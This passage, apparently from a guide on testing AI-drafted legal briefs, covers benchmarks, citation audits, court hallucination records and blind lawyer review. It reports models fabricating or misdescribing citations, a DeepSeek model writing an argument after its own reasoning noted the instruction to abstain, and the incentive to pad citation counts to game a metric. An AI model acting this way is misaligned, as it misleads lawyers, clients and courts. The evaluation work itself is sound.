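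They scored both sides' briefs with BriefCatch, editing software for lawyers that gives marks out of 100 for features such as sentence length, transitions, word choice and avoidance of jargon. As a rough measure of substance, they counted the Supreme Court precedents in each brief's table of authorities. For both measures, they subtracted the respondent's figure from the petitioner's, as with Blackmun's grades.

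The writing score had no detectable link with the justices' votes, and scores from Grammarly, a general writing program, gave much the same result. The votes were linked to the number of precedents cited. When the petitioner cited about 19 more than the respondent, the petitioner's predicted chance of winning a justice's vote rose from 62 to 69 percent, and with about 39 more it rose to 75 percent. Corley and Feldman conclude that the justices seem to respond more to substance than to style.

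That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Most of these briefs came from competent professionals and scored within a few points of 74, so the study can't show what happens when one side writes very badly. An earlier study by Feldman, which used a different measure of writing and did not control for oral argument, found that the justices tend to favour the better-written brief. The result for precedents is also fragile. It passes a one-sided test, which counts only a link in the expected direction, but on the published rounded figures it would narrowly miss the two-sided 5 percent standard. Lax's objection also applies here, because a side with the law in its favour has more precedents to cite. Corley and Feldman do not claim that adding citations improves a brief, and they acknowledge that there is "no objective definition of quality".

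Neither a readability score nor a citation count would be safe to use as a pass mark for an AI system. A language model can shorten its sentences and cut the jargon on request without changing the reasoning. It can also add twenty precedents in a few seconds, whether or not they are relevant or even real. The lawyers in the study were writing for nine justices, but a developer who knew that the citation count decided the result would have a strong reason to pad it.

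### What polish used to show

Readers once had a better reason to trust good prose, because writing it could expose weaknesses in the argument. In *The brief on my desk is good*, James Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, describes rewriting a paragraph for the fourth time the night before a brief was due. The new sentence needed a clause he had not intended to write. In adding it, he had to acknowledge a weakness he had been avoiding for two weeks, and he started the argument again.

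Mixon worked out his arguments by writing them. It was hard to write a clear, well-ordered brief without encountering the problems in its argument, so a polished brief was good evidence that someone had encountered them. He recalls that a partner would skim his memo and tell him to file it, without rereading the cases. A language model produces the same polish without the two weeks of work, so polish no longer shows that anyone has done that work.

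A lawyer who had struggled through four versions of the deadline paragraph in Reyes's brief would probably have asked when the 30 days begin. A model can write an elegant paragraph on the arithmetic without ever considering that question, and the style would not reveal the omission. Mixon now looks up the citations and reads the cases, and he sometimes finds that they do not support a confidently written sentence.

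Mixon's essay is one experienced reader's account and offers no measurements. Polish was never proof of a sound argument, and Mixon acknowledges that some lawyers were fluent but shallow before AI, though he says that fluency now takes no effort. He writes much about the training of young lawyers, and he worries even about a sound brief if no lawyer has thought it through. That last worry is not relevant to a test of argument quality, since a sound argument is sound whoever or whatever wrote it. But reviewers who spent their careers treating polish as evidence of work may give an AI brief credit for work that nobody did. They should check the authorities and the facts before they form an opinion of the writing.

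### Questions with fixed answers

Because legal arguments often lack an agreed correct answer, researchers can instead test AI only on questions that have one. A benchmark is a standard set of such questions. The best known in law, *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), contains 162 tasks from 36 data sources, and lawyers took a leading part in writing and choosing them.

The tasks cover six types of legal reasoning. Four follow the steps that American law schools teach. In Guha and colleagues' example, a court must determine the principal place of business of a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. Issue-spotting means identifying that question. Rule-recall means knowing that, under a Supreme Court decision, the answer is the place from which senior officers direct the company. Rule-application means connecting the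 rule to the fact that the chief executive and the board work in California, and rule-conclusion means giving California as the answer. The other two types are interpretation of legal texts and rhetorical understanding, which includes recognising the purpose of a passage of argument.

Ho, who helped create LegalBench, and Martin report that the top score on it was nearly 89 percent in August 2026. On 13 October, Vals AI's public leaderboard, *LegalBench* (2026), listed Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56 percent, and the next two models were within 0.3 points. Even the top model therefore gets about one answer in nine wrong.

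The scores don't separate models very well. Claude Opus 4, which Unikowsky used for his Supreme Court experiment, scored 83.07 percent on the same leaderboard without extended reasoning. The later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.57 percent. If the later model drafts much better briefs, the half-point difference barely reflects it.

Some of the fixed answers are also open to argument. One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model was marked wrong for answering Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, even though it also mentioned Rule 4. A lawyer would have asked the client which kind of notice they meant. Vals AI calls the question tricky because both rules deal with notice and the question only implies notice of a lawsuit.

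A larger limitation is that a brief requires much more than a series of short answers. Of the eight components of quality, LegalBench comes closest to testing issue coverage and valid reasoning, but mostly in small pieces. It does not show whether a system that chooses its own authorities will cite only real ones and describe them correctly, or whether it will stay faithful to a long record. It also does not test finding and answering the other side's best case, deciding which points to drop, or persuading a judge. Reyes's system could answer every question about a 30-day deadline correctly and still omit *Lane v. Pruitt*. Guha and colleagues say that their six types are not exhaustive and that the tasks lean towards American law. The tasks are also public, so a model's training data may include some of the answers.

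An exam in Poland shows that a model can get satisfactory marks on multiple-choice legal questions and still fail at written legal reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. One part has 50 questions, each with three possible answers and one correct one. The other gives candidates two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. Anyone who saw only the models' satisfactory scores on the questions would have expected them to pass the written part, but none did. Among other weaknesses, they hallucinated, cited legal provisions wrongly and argued with poor logic. Karp and colleagues describe a similar gap in earlier research on Brazil's bar exam, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but did badly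 at drafting. The Polish test used models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so current systems might well pass. It also asked for a judgment, which is a different task from writing a brief.

A benchmark is still useful for ruling out weak models. A model that often fails to recognise the issue in a short set of facts is unlikely to handle a full record, and testing for this takes little effort. The choice between two models near the top of the benchmark has to be based on briefs they have written.

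| Measure | What it captures | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | Whether the court granted the request | The facts, the judge, the opponent and luck; a false citation that nobody notices counts as a success |
| A judge's grade for oral argument | One experienced listener's view of substance and delivery together | How easy the case was to argue, and how far the judge already agreed |
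| Writing score | Sentence length, word choice, transitions and jargon | A model can raise it without improving the argument |
| Number of precedents cited | Roughly how much authority a side has found | The side with better law has more to cite; irrelevant and invented cases raise the count |
| Polished prose | Fluency, and formerly also the work behind it | A model can produce it without that work |
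| LegalBench score | Accuracy on mostly short questions in six types of legal reasoning | Debatable answers, possible exposure in training, a lean towards American law, and no full briefs |

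## Checking citations, quotations and facts

Someone has to check each claim in a brief, because a benchmark score doesn't show whether that brief's authorities are real or whether its facts match the record. A lawyer who files a brief already has a legal duty to do this.

In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (Bush, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. The briefs were filed in three appeals that grew out of a town's fireworks show. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges did not expressly find that AI had produced the fakes. Quoting a California court, the judges wrote that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read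 and verified". A single fake case can justify a sanction, even if real cases support the same point. The court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs.

Before ruling, the judges told the lawyers to supply a copy of every authority, highlight each quotation, and say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused. A tester who keeps records of this kind for every test brief can later show what the reviewers checked.

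### The audit, step by step

The audit starts by splitting the brief into claims that a reviewer can mark as right or wrong. Suppose a draft for Reyes says, "Cole had her email address, so under section 12 and *Harper v. Dunn* his list came 11 days late." That sentence makes at least four claims: Cole had the address, section 12 sets a limit of 30 days, *Harper* applies the limit to landlords who can email the tenant, and the list arrived on day 41. A reviewer who marks the whole sentence as one claim may check only the arithmetic and approve the rest unchecked.

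The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes a similar method for grading long legal answers, in which Enguehard and colleagues divide each answer into small legal data points. According to the survey, this is closer to how lawyers judge correctness and omissions. A language model can draft the list of claims, but a person should compare it with the brief, because nobody will check a claim the model left out.

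One citation in the *Whiting* briefs shows why the reference and each proposition it supports need separate checks. The brief cited a 2022 decision called *Jones v. Hamilton Cnty.* for the standard that appeal judges apply when they review certain sanctions. The volume and page number lead to an unrelated case about unfair competition. There is a real *Jones v. Hamilton County*, an unpublished decision from 2023, and it does state that standard. But the brief also cited *Jones* for the rule that self-represented litigants are exempt from those sanctions, whereas the court in the real case had upheld them.

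Software is good at checking whether an authority exists. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free tool, Citation Lookup, that finds the case at a given citation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the tool handles one citation at a time, but developers can use a separate service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. If the software finds nothing, a person has to search elsewhere, since no database is complete. The Sixth Circuit judges looked for one case on Westlaw and in their own archive, and examined three trial-court decisions with a similar name, before they gave up. If the software finds a case, the reviewer should compare the name, court and year, because otherwise the false reference for *Jones* might pass.

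A real case may no longer be good law, because a higher court has reversed it or a later decision has overruled it. Citators are databases that track how later decisions treated a case. The established ones require paid subscriptions, and the Free Law Project is building a free one. A lawyer still has to read the later decision, because it may have overturned only a part of the case that the brief doesn't rely on.

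Software can also compare each quotation with its source, character by character. One of the *Whiting* briefs attributed three quotations to the Supreme Court decision *Fox v. Vice*, but none of them appears in it. When a quotation is genuine, a lawyer should read the sentences around it in case they limit or reverse its meaning.

A lawyer has to decide whether a source supports the proposition it is cited for. The *Whiting* briefs cited a real Supreme Court case, *United Student Aid Funds v. Espinosa*, to argue that the trial judge had set unfair deadlines and denied access to electronic filing. That case is about a bankruptcy in which a creditor never received a summons. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research products, considers such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because the authority is real and the statement of law may be correct. Software can help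 by finding the most relevant passage for the lawyer to read. The model's own explanation cannot replace that reading. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns that the legal citations a model generates are not sufficient evidence that its reasoning is faithful.

The reviewer then checks each factual statement against the record. A program can match dates and sums and find the cited page, but a lawyer has to judge whether a summary is fair. In *Whiting*, one argument in the brief was that the trial judge had imposed sanctions on his own initiative and without warning. The whole argument failed because the city had in fact filed a motion asking for them.

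Missing adverse authority is the hardest problem to find, because nothing in the brief points to it. In a closed case, the tester can start with the decisions that the opponent and the court cited. For a new dispute, a lawyer should search independently before reading the draft, so that it doesn't influence the search. Software can list every later decision that cites *Harper v. Dunn*, which might include *Lane v. Pruitt*. The lawyer then decides whether *Lane* binds the court and whether leaving it out would mislead.

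Finally, the reviewer records how severe each error is, using the list of serious errors written before the test. The Sixth Circuit deliberately left typing mistakes, sloppy citations and doubtful cases out of its count, and the judges said that including them would have made the count far higher. A tester should record these too, but separately. The table shows part of an audit of a bad draft for Reyes.

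| Claim in the draft | Reviewer's finding | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Section 12 sets a limit of 30 days | Correct | None |
| *Miller v. Oakes* makes a late list void | No such case | Serious |
| *Harper v. Dunn* calls email "the tenant's true address" | The case is real but does not contain the words | Serious |
| *Harper* discusses email on page 14 | The passage is on page 15 | Minor |
| Cole never sent a list | His email of 11 July contains one | Serious |
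| No mention of *Lane v. Pruitt* | Binding decision against Reyes, not disclosed | Serious |

Even a complete audit of this kind can pass a poor brief. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, that tested how well AI models write briefs, using court records from the Free Law Project's archives. The audit would catch some of the errors Harvey found, such as reliance on decisions that courts had set aside. But it would not catch other mistakes that even the strongest models sometimes made, such as conceding points the client did not need to give up or dropping strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks says catching these mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

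### Error rates in legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), which Ho and Martin cite, is the best-known measurement of errors in legal research products, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their plan before collecting the results. The products' hallucination rates ranged from 17 to 33 percent, lower than that of GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. The study was later published in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2025, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

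These figures don't apply to current products, but errors from such tools still reach courts. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, the court warned that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal provider.

A later study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), compared AI products with practising lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions in July 2025. Lawyers from one US firm received the same questions and instructions, had two weeks to answer, and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer blind. Accuracy counted for 50 percent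 of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) for 40 percent, and appropriateness (whether the answer was clear and ready to share) for 10 percent.

The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers 69 percent. ChatGPT matched the legal products' average of 80 percent on accuracy but scored six points lower on authoritativeness, which suggests that access to legal databases helped the legal products find better sources. The AI products outscored the lawyers on all three criteria, but the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. On a question about a California law on sales through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers understood from the word "sponsor" that it was about securities and scored 100 percent, while some of the AI products answered as if it were about real estate.

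The lawyers lost marks partly because they wrote less. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profits, their answer left out the exceptions and scored 18 percent, while the AI products explained the exceptions at length and scored at least 80 percent. Vals AI thinks shorter answers may reflect a more commercial style. A client might have been satisfied with some of the shorter answers, but not with one that omitted the exceptions.

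Vals AI also reports that the AI products did better on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. These margins must have been calculated from different averages than the overall scores, because they imply that the AI products led by at least 21 points overall, while the overall scores show a lead of five to nine. The overall scores are safer to use.

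A score of 75 percent does not mean that 75 percent of the answers were safe to file. Under the marking guide, an answer can earn up to three points for accuracy, three for authoritativeness and two for appropriateness. A correct, well-written answer whose citation doesn't support it can earn full marks for accuracy and appropriateness and one point for authoritativeness. If the points convert proportionally, that answer gets 50 percent for accuracy, 13.3 for authoritativeness and 10 for appropriateness, a total of about 73 percent, which is above the lawyers' average. The same answer with no citation would score 60 percent. The study therefore can't replace a count of unsupported citations, and its scores aren't comparable with the earlier figures of 17 to 33 percent.

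The choice of products is another weakness. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so those who expected a poor result could keep it from being published. vLex agreed to take part and then withdrew. It said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were also absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Magesh and Surani had tested products from these two companies, so the later study can't show whether those products improved.

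Vals AI acknowledges further limits. Each question was a single prompt with no follow-up, and the prompt named the jurisdiction to search, which made finding sources easier. The study did not ask anyone to find material supporting a particular argument, as writing a brief requires. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

Newer tests give models whole pieces of legal work. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, Harvey words each task like a request from a partner to a junior lawyer, and each task has its own grading criteria. Vals AI (2026) published results on 19 November from a private set of tasks. The models ranked 40th to 44th, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, all scored below 5 percent, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee useful legal work. Each model gets a single accuracy figure, which doesn't separate fabricated citations from other failures.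 A firm that wants to know its own system's citation error rate will have to run an audit.

### Testing arguments from precedent

Some checks of reasoning can run automatically if the facts come in a fixed form. Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested a classic three-step argument in which lawyers compare their case with earlier ones. The deposit dispute shows how it works:

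1. Reyes cites *Harper v. Dunn* and points to what the two cases share: the landlord could reach the tenant by email, and the tenant won.
2. Cole replies that *Harper* is different, perhaps because the tenant there had asked for the list by email. He then cites *Lane v. Pruitt*, in which the tenant also left no postal address and the landlord won.
3. Reyes answers that *Lane* is different because the tenant's email account had stopped working, while hers worked throughout.

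Zhang and colleagues used American trade-secret law, which researchers have reduced to 26 standard factors, such as "the employee agreed not to disclose" or "the information was open to reverse engineering". Each factor favours one side. A program generated 90 sets of three cases, made up of a current dispute and two precedents, with about 12 factors per case. In May 2025, eight models wrote the three-step argument for each set. GPT-4.1 then listed the factors that each argument claimed for each case, and software compared them with the factors in the original cases.

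This gave three measures. Faithfulness is 100 percent minus the number of false factors as a percentage of all the real factors in the set. A factor counts as false if the model assigns it to a case that doesn't have it, even if another case does. Factor use is the share of real factors that the model mentioned for the right case. Abstention is whether the model followed its instructions to say so and stop in the 30 sets where the current dispute had nothing in common with either precedent.

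| Model | Faithfulness, standard sets (%) | Factor use, standard sets (%) | Correct abstentions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 85.2 | 26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.4 | 77.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4 | 72.6 | 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.5 | 69.5 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.4 | 64.6 | 0 |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.7 | 61.4 | 17 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 97.0 | 54.0 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0 | 42.5 | 0 |

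Zhang and colleagues call faithfulness above 90 percent high, but it is less impressive when errors are counted per argument. With about 36 factors in a set, a score of 96.4 percent means an average of 1.3 false factors per argument. GPT-4o's 99.6 percent means one false factor in about every eight arguments, an error rate that would soon get a lawyer into trouble for misdescribing precedents.

Factor use is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini mentioned fewer than half of the factors, so it probably missed useful points. But a good advocate leaves some facts out, so mentioning 100 percent of the factors isn't necessarily ideal.

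The abstention results are the most worrying for court use. Three models never stopped when they should have, and a fourth stopped once. In one case, a DeepSeek model's reasoning included the instruction to stop if the cases had nothing in common, but the model wrote the argument anyway. Most of the factors in these baseless arguments were real, so a reviewer who checked only facts and citations might pass an argument that had no basis in the precedents.

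These models are old, and current ones may do much better. The cases were also synthetic, and the researchers only spot-checked GPT-4.1's lists of factors. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) extends the approach with a program that uses formal rules to calculate the correct analysis for each pair of cases. That gives the test a reliable answer key, but only for disputes already coded as factors. It doesn't test whether a model can find the relevant facts in documents such as emails and leases.

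A tester can use the abstention test without any coding by including a few disputes with no honest argument on the main point. In a version where Cole sent his list on day 12, Reyes's system should report that section 12 doesn't help her. A system that still writes three pages confidently arguing about the deadline has failed, even if every case it cites is real.

### Court decisions on AI errors

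The number of court decisions about AI errors keeps rising, but it doesn't give an error rate, which still requires testing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the main database of these decisions. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

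Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of filings in which they could have occurred. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't track all use of AI in court filings, and nobody knows how many documents have been filed with AI help. If the total were 20,000, 2,184 bad ones would be about 11 percent of them, but if it were 20 million, they would be about 0.01 percent.

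The number of errors is unknown too. A fake case enters the database only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it and someone reports the decision. In *Whiting*, a footnote in the city's brief led the judges to investigate. The rise in entries since 2023 probably reflects more errors, more use of AI and more careful reading by judges.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587, but this doesn't show which group makes more errors per filing. Lee (2026) gives the same warning about *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, in which 64 percent of entries concern people without lawyers. The database also can't be used to rank products. ChatGPT is the tool named most often in US entries involving lawyers, but most of those entries don't name a tool.

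The database is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict analysed 3,609 documented errors and classed 53 percent as invented cases, 26 percent as misdescriptions of real cases and 20 percent as false quotations. The true share of misdescriptions is probably higher, because they are harder to catch than invented cases.

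### From error rates per citation to error rates per brief

A low error rate per citation can still mean a high chance of error in a brief. Suppose each citation has a 1 percent chance of being fabricated or unsupported, and the errors are independent. A brief with 30 citations then has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). At 0.1 percent per citation, the chance is 3 percent. A lawyer who catches nine errors in ten would reduce the rate per citation from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

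If each brief has 30 citations, keeping the share of briefs with a bad citation below 2 percent requires a rate per citation below about 0.067 percent, or one in 1,500. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 150 clean briefs contain 4,500 clean citations and 3/4,500 is 0.067 percent.

In practice, errors cluster. The Sixth Circuit quoted an earlier court's explanation that hallucinations are more likely when little or no authority supports what the lawyer wants to say. A model may cite accurately in ordinary deposit disputes but invent many citations when no court has decided the point. Suppose it gets 10 percent of citations wrong in one brief out of ten and none in the others. The average is still 1 percent per citation, but the share of briefs with at least one error falls from 26 percent, if errors are independent, to about 9.6 percent. The briefs with errors now average about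 three each, compared with just over one if errors are independent.

When fabricated citations cluster in certain briefs, a tester can't calculate how many clients are at risk from the rate per citation alone, and has to count the affected briefs directly. Clustering also makes the 4,500 citations weaker evidence than they seem, as with repeated drafts of one dispute, so it is safer to treat the sample size as 150 briefs. If a lawyer reviewing a real draft finds one fabricated case, that is a reason to recheck every other citation, including those that have already passed a quick look.

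## Running a blind review by lawyers

A brief can pass every check in the audit and still argue the wrong point, so lawyers have to judge whether the argument is good. The tester has to keep the lawyers' opinions of AI from affecting that judgement.

### How a label changes a mark

Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, measured how much that opinion matters. They wrote two acknowledgements of debt, one-page documents in which a tenant admits owing rent, and used no AI for either. One ran to about 200 words and the other, with more detail, to about 250. They then asked 75 lawyers and law students, recruited through a Czech university and social media, to rate both documents from 1 to 5. For 39 of the participants, a banner called the short document AI-generated and the long one human-crafted. The other 36 saw the banners the other way round.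 These were the average marks for correctness:

| Document | With the "human" banner | With the "AI" banner |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Long | 4.87 | 4.44 |

Participants rated the same text almost half a point lower when they thought a machine had written it. They generally preferred the long document, but with the AI banner it scored slightly below the short one with the human banner. For correctness, 35 people rated the supposedly human document higher, 7 rated the supposedly AI-generated one higher, and 33 rated them equal. Students seemed to react more strongly than lawyers, though that difference could easily be chance.

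These were simple forms rather than arguments, and the survey dates from early 2024. Lawyers who now use AI every day may be less suspicious of it, but some may be too generous, and either bias would distort a comparison.

### Setting up the review

Reviewers should practise in the field, because a housing lawyer, for example, knows which arguments about a deposit deadline a judge will take seriously. They should also have no connection with the developer or with the human writers, whose style a colleague may recognise.

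To hide authorship, the tester should remove names, file metadata, letterheads and signs of a chatbot, such as a closing offer to revise the draft, and put every text into one template. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), researchers entered an AI model in the exams that law reviews, which are academic journals, use to test applicants on citation format. They transcribed its answers into the medium and layout of the human submissions so that editors could grade them as usual. Where a journal could not grade blind, it applied the same rubric knowing which entry was the model's. A tester who cannot blind every review should report the unblinded results separately.

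The briefs should also be the same length, because a longer one can look more thorough. It is best to give every writer the same page limit in advance, since cutting a finished human brief to the length of an AI brief may remove its best paragraph.

The tester can check whether the disguise worked by asking reviewers to guess which texts are by AI. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) did this with 50 law students. The tester should ask only after the marks are in, or reviewers will look for clues as they read. If half of 100 texts are by AI, a reviewer who is only guessing will get about 50 right, and more than 60 would be hard to explain by luck. In that case, the tester should ask what gave the texts away.

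The briefs under review should include some written by humans and of known quality, such as a strong one and a mediocre one from closed cases that a separate panel has already graded. If reviewers rank the mediocre brief above the strong one, their marks for the AI system are weak evidence of its quality. The tester should also randomise the order of the briefs, because reviewers read the twentieth brief of the day less patiently than the first.

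At least three reviewers should read each text without consulting one another. Each should give a short reason for their mark and separately flag any serious error, citing the line where it occurs. Without the reasons, nobody can later tell whether marks differ because of an oversight or a difference of legal opinion.

### Rubrics and pairwise comparison

With a rubric, a reviewer marks each brief on its own. This can show whether the brief reaches the pass mark and where it falls short, but strict and lenient reviewers will give the same brief different totals. In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two briefs for the same side of the same dispute and picks the better one. The reviewer's strictness no longer matters, and most people find it easier to choose between briefs than to decide whether an argument deserves five points or six. But one brief wins even if both are terrible, so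 a tester needs the rubric to decide whether a system passes. The tester can use pairwise comparisons to rank systems against each other and against lawyers.

Simple win rates can mislead if one system happened to face weaker opponents. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each writer a strength, *s*, and assuming that the chance of A's text beating B's depends only on the difference between their strengths:

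Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A))

The odds that A beats B are then e^(*s*_A − *s*_B). A 75 percent win rate means 75 wins for every 25 losses, or odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to a difference in strength of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. If B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, their difference in strength is 0.69. The two differences add up to 1.79, so the model predicts that A would beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86 percent of the time, even if no reviewer compared the two. In practice, software finds the set of strengths that makes all the reviewers' choices most probable.

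Only differences in strength matter, so the analyst has to fix the scale, usually by setting the average strength to zero. If the system's strength is 0.3 and a specialist's in the same review is 0.8, the specialist should win about 62 percent of comparisons with the system. A strength of 0.3 can't be used to judge whether a brief is fit to file. The model also assumes that everything being compared can be placed on one scale, so it can't represent reviewers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

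### When reviewers disagree

Suppose two housing lawyers each mark the same 100 briefs as pass or fail, with these results:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 70 | 10 |
| First reviewer fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 percent of the briefs, but since each of them passes 80 percent, chance alone would produce 68 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for inter-rater agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

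κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. With only 100 briefs, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.62.

Kappa also depends on how many briefs pass. If the reviewers had passed the same 40 briefs, failed the same 40 and split on the other 20, ten each way, raw agreement would still be 80 percent but kappa would be 0.60. The tester should therefore publish the whole table. It also shows that when one of these reviewers fails a brief, the other agrees only half the time, which would be especially important to a firm relying on a single reviewer.

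Some disagreement between reviewers is noise, as when a reviewer is tired, misreads the rubric or overlooks a date, and would mark the brief differently on a second reading. Reviewers can also disagree about the law. Two careful reviewers might differ on whether *Harper v. Dunn* or *Lane v. Pruitt* is closer to the facts of the Reyes dispute.

To separate noise from real disagreement, the tester can show each reviewer the other's reasons, without a name, and ask whether the mark should change. Suppose that for 12 of the 20 briefs on which the reviewers split, one reviewer admits to having missed something, and the revised marks give five passes and seven failures. Both reviewers stand by their marks on the other eight. The tester can then report 75 passes, 17 failures and 8 contested briefs, give the pass rate as between 75 and 83 percent, and describe the legal point that divided the reviewers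 on the eight. Averaging the marks would make those eight briefs look mediocre, even though one lawyer thought each of them good. The tester should still calculate kappa from the original marks, because the revised ones are no longer independent. The tester can also check for noise by giving each reviewer a few briefs twice, some weeks apart.

If one reviewer reports a serious error, such as a cited case that does not exist, and two others noticed nothing, someone has to check it rather than go with the majority.

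### Sixteen law professors

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that had many of these features and favoured AI. The researchers recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions that students typically ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, ten of each of four kinds: what a case or statute says, how a doctrine works, how the law applies to invented facts, and why a rule exists. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM drew on the casebook to do so.

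The researchers standardised the formatting, randomised which answer appeared on the left, and asked the professors which one they would rather give a student. No professor judged their own answers, and none could declare a tie. The professors made 2,918 choices, some between two AI answers.

The AI answers beat the professors' answers 75.33 percent of the time, or about 3 to 1. The result was much the same for all four kinds of question. Every professor chose the AI answers more often than colleagues' answers, and the one who chose them least often still did so in 56 percent of cases. The professors varied widely in how often their own answers beat those of the AI systems, from 51 percent of comparisons for the best professor to 3 percent for the worst.

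Professors reviewing the answers could also flag one as poor enough to harm a student's learning. On average, 3.53 percent of an AI answer's reviewers flagged it, compared with 12.06 percent for a professor's answer. The averages for individual professors' answers ranged from 1 percent to almost 40 percent, so the best professor had a lower rate than either AI system.

A Bradley-Terry ranking can add information by using the choices between two AI answers as well as those between an AI and a professor. Gemini won 75.92 percent of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM won 74.75 percent, so they look practically equal, but Gemini won about 60 percent of the comparisons between the two. The ranking put Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. These figures don't quite fit the model, under which two systems with such similar records against the professors should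 have split their own comparisons at about 52 to 48.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors shared a professional standard and were not just following private taste. Part of their evidence is weak. They calculated how often two judges chose the same answer when at least two had seen the same pair, one answer by Gemini and one by a professor. Average agreement was about 77 percent for policy questions, 68 percent for questions on cases and statutes, and 65 percent for the other two kinds. They compared these figures with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given how many judges had chosen Gemini for each pair. But agreement will usually exceed that minimum even without a shared standard. If four judges chose by tossing coins, two of them would agree 50 percent of the time on average, while the minimum would average 37.5 percent.

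Chance agreement is a fairer baseline. Two judges who each picked Gemini 76 percent of the time, regardless of the answers, would agree on about 63 percent of pairs. By that standard, the judges showed real agreement on the policy questions, with a kappa of roughly 0.4, but for the other three kinds of question kappa was only around 0.1. Better evidence for the claim is that judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer if it had also done well with other judges.

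The researchers also tested whether style explained the preference for AI. They measured seven features of the wording, including length, readability, confident tone and references to legal authority, and calculated how often each AI system would be expected to win based on those features alone. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had almost twice the odds of winning. Answers that were easier to read or used teaching devices, such as questions to the student, were more likely to lose. The other four features made no clear difference. The AI systems won more often than predicted, so the seven features do not fully explain their success. The remaining advantage may come from better legal content, but it could also come from qualities of style that the researchers did not measure.

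Length was not perfectly matched, either. The researchers told the AI systems to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if necessary. They based that range on the professors' sample answers, but a quarter of those were shorter than 50 words.

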